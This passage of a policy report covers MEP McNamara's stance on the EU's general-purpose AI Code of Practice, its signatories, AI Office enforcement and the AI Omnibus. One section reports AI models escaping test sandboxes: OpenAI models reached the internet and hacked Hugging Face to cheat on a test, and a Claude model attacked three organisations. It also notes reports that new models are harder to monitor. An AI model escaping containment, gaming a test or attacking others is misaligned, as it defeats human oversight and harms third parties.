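Industry representatives also objected to the final Code. In *AI Act* (2025), a statement issued on publication day, the technology industry association CCIA Europe said that the Code still imposed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Its policy manager, Boniface de Champris, acknowledged that the safety measures were clearer and more streamlined but called them overly prescriptive, citing external evaluations as an example. CCIA Europe argued that important measures went beyond the AI Act and that signatories would be worse off than companies that did not sign. It also wanted more time because the Commission had not yet published the guidelines meant to accompany the Code.

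The association was particularly unhappy with the copyright chapter, which it said had "worsened". It objected to "new" measures on handling complaints, search engines and ways for rights holders to opt out. The March draft already covered all three subjects, although CCIA Europe may have meant that the wording had become stricter. The March draft, for instance, only "encouraged" companies with search engines to ensure that a website's refusal to allow AI training did not make the website harder to find.

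Both sets of critics could be right, since they were mostly discussing different parts of the Code. The MEPs lost most clearly on what companies must publish, while CCIA Europe objected most strongly to the provisions on copyright and outside evaluation. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that nobody he had spoken to was happy, but that model providers seemed unhappier than civil society. That makes it less likely that the companies dictated the final text, though lobbyists have good reason to sound dissatisfied while the Commission is seeking their clients' signatures.

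The drafters explained their choices mainly by citing the Act and the amount of work involved. In March they said they had tried to give guidance on identifying risks while keeping the process "practical and feasible". They had removed some fixed schedules and duplicate requirements after companies complained of paperwork that did little for safety. In their statement on the final chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs present the chapter as one way for providers of the most advanced models to meet their legal obligations. On that view, shortening the Code does not reduce what the Act requires.

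The Commission made a similar defence when it replied to the French Senate's opinion on the drafting. It described the Code as the work of independent experts and a compromise shaped by more than a thousand participants, and said it had passed the Senate's opinion to those experts before they finished the text. The Senate, which had no formal role, could therefore get its views to the drafters, as the MEPs had in March. But the MEPs' complaint in July was about changes made after that, and in describing a broad compromise, the Commission did not explain who saw those changes before publication.

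## Why did McNamara endorse the Code a week later, and what has happened since?

On 16 July 2025, a week after the five MEPs' questions became public, McNamara and Benifei, as co-chairs of the working group, welcomed the finished Code in a European Parliament press release headed "Lead MEPs react to general-purpose AI code of practice". McNamara is not known to have explained the change of tone. The wording suggests that he and Benifei thought an imperfect Code was worth having if the AI Office enforced it. By early December 2026 the Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about serious incidents, but the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company.

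### The statement of 16 July 2025

MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025) reports that the co-chairs called the Code a "compromise that retains core protections" and said it had survived intense lobbying, time pressure and geopolitical tensions. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* also quotes the phrase "a necessary first layer of protection" from their statement, and reports that the two MEPs were worried about how companies would put the Code into practice.

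The fullest account is CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. In it, the co-chairs acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics shaped the drafting, but said the result balanced industry's concerns against civil society's demands, particularly on transparency, risk monitoring and fundamental rights. They asked every provider to show good faith by signing the Code and carrying it out in full, and warned against merely symbolic signatures. They said the Code's effectiveness would depend on whether the AI Office could monitor companies and act against them when necessary, and urged the Commission and member states to resist attempts to dilute the Code.

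The co-chairs' admission about lobbying is striking in an endorsement, but vague. In these accounts, they do not name a company, a government or a provision that changed under pressure. McNamara had made much the same claim in *The Irish Times* three weeks earlier, so the statement gave the claim more official weight without adding evidence.

### Does the statement contradict the July questions?

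The two texts are hardest to reconcile on transparency and risk. In the questions, McNamara and his colleagues complained that the drafters had removed public transparency and weakened risk assessment. A week later, he and Benifei praised the Code's balance on nearly the same subjects. On its own, this looks like a change of mind.

McNamara may instead have endorsed a different text from the one he had criticized. If the drafters restored the public transparency measure in the last few days before publication, he could have welcomed the Code without lowering his standards.

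The co-chairs' words fit better with support for a text they still thought flawed. A "compromise" that "retains core protections" has presumably lost some others, and a "first layer" implies that more should follow. Their plea against dilution also makes sense, since they had just complained of it. They could consistently object to late cuts and then, once the text was final, ask companies to honour what remained. Benifei made this argument in a separate comment reported by Andrews: "Model providers obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code." McNamara may have agreed, but he is not on record as making that argument.

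The statement may also be cautious partly because McNamara and Benifei issued it as co-chairs of a cross-party group and had to agree on every line, whereas five MEPs had put the questions in their own names. It is therefore difficult to attribute any particular sentence to McNamara. But Benifei had signed the questions too, so McNamara was not softening his criticism for a colleague who had been happy with the draft all along.

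The most convincing reading is therefore that the co-chairs supported the Code despite its flaws. In the published accounts of their statement, however, they do not address why providers had reportedly received the final draft when the Parliament had not been consulted, so their endorsement left that complaint unresolved.

### Who signed

The co-chairs were appealing to undecided companies. Agence Europe reported in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* that, the day after publication, Meta and Google were still studying the text and OpenAI was reviewing it before deciding.

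Google, OpenAI and most of the other large American developers eventually signed the Code, but Meta refused. The European Commission's list of signatories also includes Amazon, IBM and European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers.

xAI's partial signature bears directly on McNamara's complaint that creators cannot find out which works a company has used for training. Because xAI did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, the Code commits it to nothing on that subject, although the AI Act still binds it.

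The signatories have since set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. This is roughly the cooperation with the regulator that the co-chairs had presented as a benefit of signing. The taskforce also gives companies another regular channel to the AI Office, which may worry those who complained about unequal access during the drafting. However, the Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and member list.

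### What the AI Office has enforced

Nobody could test the co-chairs' condition until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Before then, the AI Office had to rely largely on cooperation. According to Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance*, Benifei said at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026 that many companies were already following many of the Code's measures against risk, but he insisted that the AI Office needed enough resources and authority to deal with such powerful companies on equal terms.

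The Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. However, the unit that would use these powers is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its staff at 36. In early October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a *New York Times* estimate of about 40 people in the Office's AI safety unit.

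In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. According to Stan, they exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test they were taking. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies had signed the whole Code. On 31 July, two days before the new powers took effect, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its safety, security and transparency work followed the Code.

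The two companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). "Our AI Office has started enforcing these rules," Virkkunen told an AI summit in Dublin that October. She said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. External evaluation had been one of the most disputed subjects in the drafting, and McNamara's working group had asked for it as early as December 2024.

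The Commission asked more questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

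The Commission may struggle to make a case. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Bloomberg's sources thought they could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Much may depend on whether the models involved were already on the market.

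Some of the MEPs' former allies are impatient for stronger enforcement. Uuk reported that Voss, who had signed the July 2025 questions with McNamara, said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, two other campaign groups, two MEPs and several researchers called for full enforcement of both the Act and the Code. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. According to Uuk's summary, they also warned that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

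This warning makes the cuts to public transparency look more important than they did in 2025. Researchers and journalists can read only summaries, so they will struggle to catch a false or careless claim. That job falls mainly to the AI Office's few dozen specialists and any outside evaluators the companies bring in.

The Commission has meanwhile begun to help companies interpret the Code. It published useful advice on Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, but only in October 2026, 15 months after the Code. The report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), explains that a signatory must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It also compares these duties with practice in other safety-critical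 industries and provides a detailed checklist.

It also deals with a different problem from the one McNamara raised about the drafting. In August 2025, Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* proposed that the AI Office and the drafters help produce a public report on how they designed the Code. The report would have covered which meetings should be closed, how to keep an open consultation from becoming overcrowded, and how to handle lobbying by very powerful companies. The Commission is not known to have published such a report.

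By the co-chairs' test, the Code has had a slow but genuine start. The AI Office did not accept the companies' voluntary disclosures as sufficient, and it demanded more information within about ten weeks of gaining its powers. But requesting information is the mildest of those powers. Until the Office opens a case or explains why it has not, there is little evidence that a signatory that breaks its commitments will face consequences.

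### The AI Omnibus

McNamara gained a much more direct role in the AI Act in January 2026, when he became the civil liberties committee's rapporteur on the AI Omnibus and could negotiate its text. He shared the work with Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative and the internal market committee's rapporteur.

The Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. When he was appointed, McNamara accepted that speed mattered but told the IAPP that "urgency cannot replace evidence, transparency, or accountability". After the committees voted in March, he said he was glad of a compromise acceptable to "at least the centrist parties", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

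The Parliament gave the Omnibus its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Sofia Globe's *European Parliament approves AI Act amendments, ‘nudifier’ ban* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The delay for stand-alone systems is 16 months. McNamara, who helped negotiate it, had worried in 2025 that a long delay would make the Act lose momentum. The Omnibus did not postpone the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, which took effect on schedule.

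The Brussels Times' *EU delays AI rules amid ban on controversial nudifier tools* (2026) reports that the law moves the enforcement of rules for certain general-purpose AI systems into the AI Office. McNamara counted a "reinforced AI Office" among the law's achievements. However, the Office has so few safety specialists that it will need more people to handle the added responsibilities.

McNamara criticized the type of law he had just helped to pass. In *Ireland's digital moment* (McNamara, 2026), published on 2 July, he defended the new deadlines, arguing that neither the member states nor the standards bodies had been ready and that industry could not reasonably comply without standards. But he viewed omnibus laws "with skepticism" because fast-track procedures can "quietly erode hard-won protections under intense lobbying pressure", and he pointed out that the Commission had proposed this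 one without an impact assessment. He wrote that the result of such laws is sometimes "just weaker" rather than simpler.

His own political group, Renew, complained instead that the simplification did not go far enough, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

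As with the Code, McNamara had criticised how a text was made while supporting the text itself. The article does not show what he was thinking in July 2025, but it makes an outright change of mind then seem less likely. He also applied the criticism to what came next, a broader Digital Omnibus that would amend the EU's data protection and cybersecurity laws. He argued that parts of it deserved far more scrutiny than a fast-track process allows. He urged the Irish government, which had just taken over the Council presidency, not to let its closeness to the technology companies decide the outcome.

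On 22 October, McNamara told the Parliament in a debate on global AI rules, "We have to start talking to people that we don't agree with" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He meant China and also the United States, whose pressure he had blamed the year before for complicating work on the Code.
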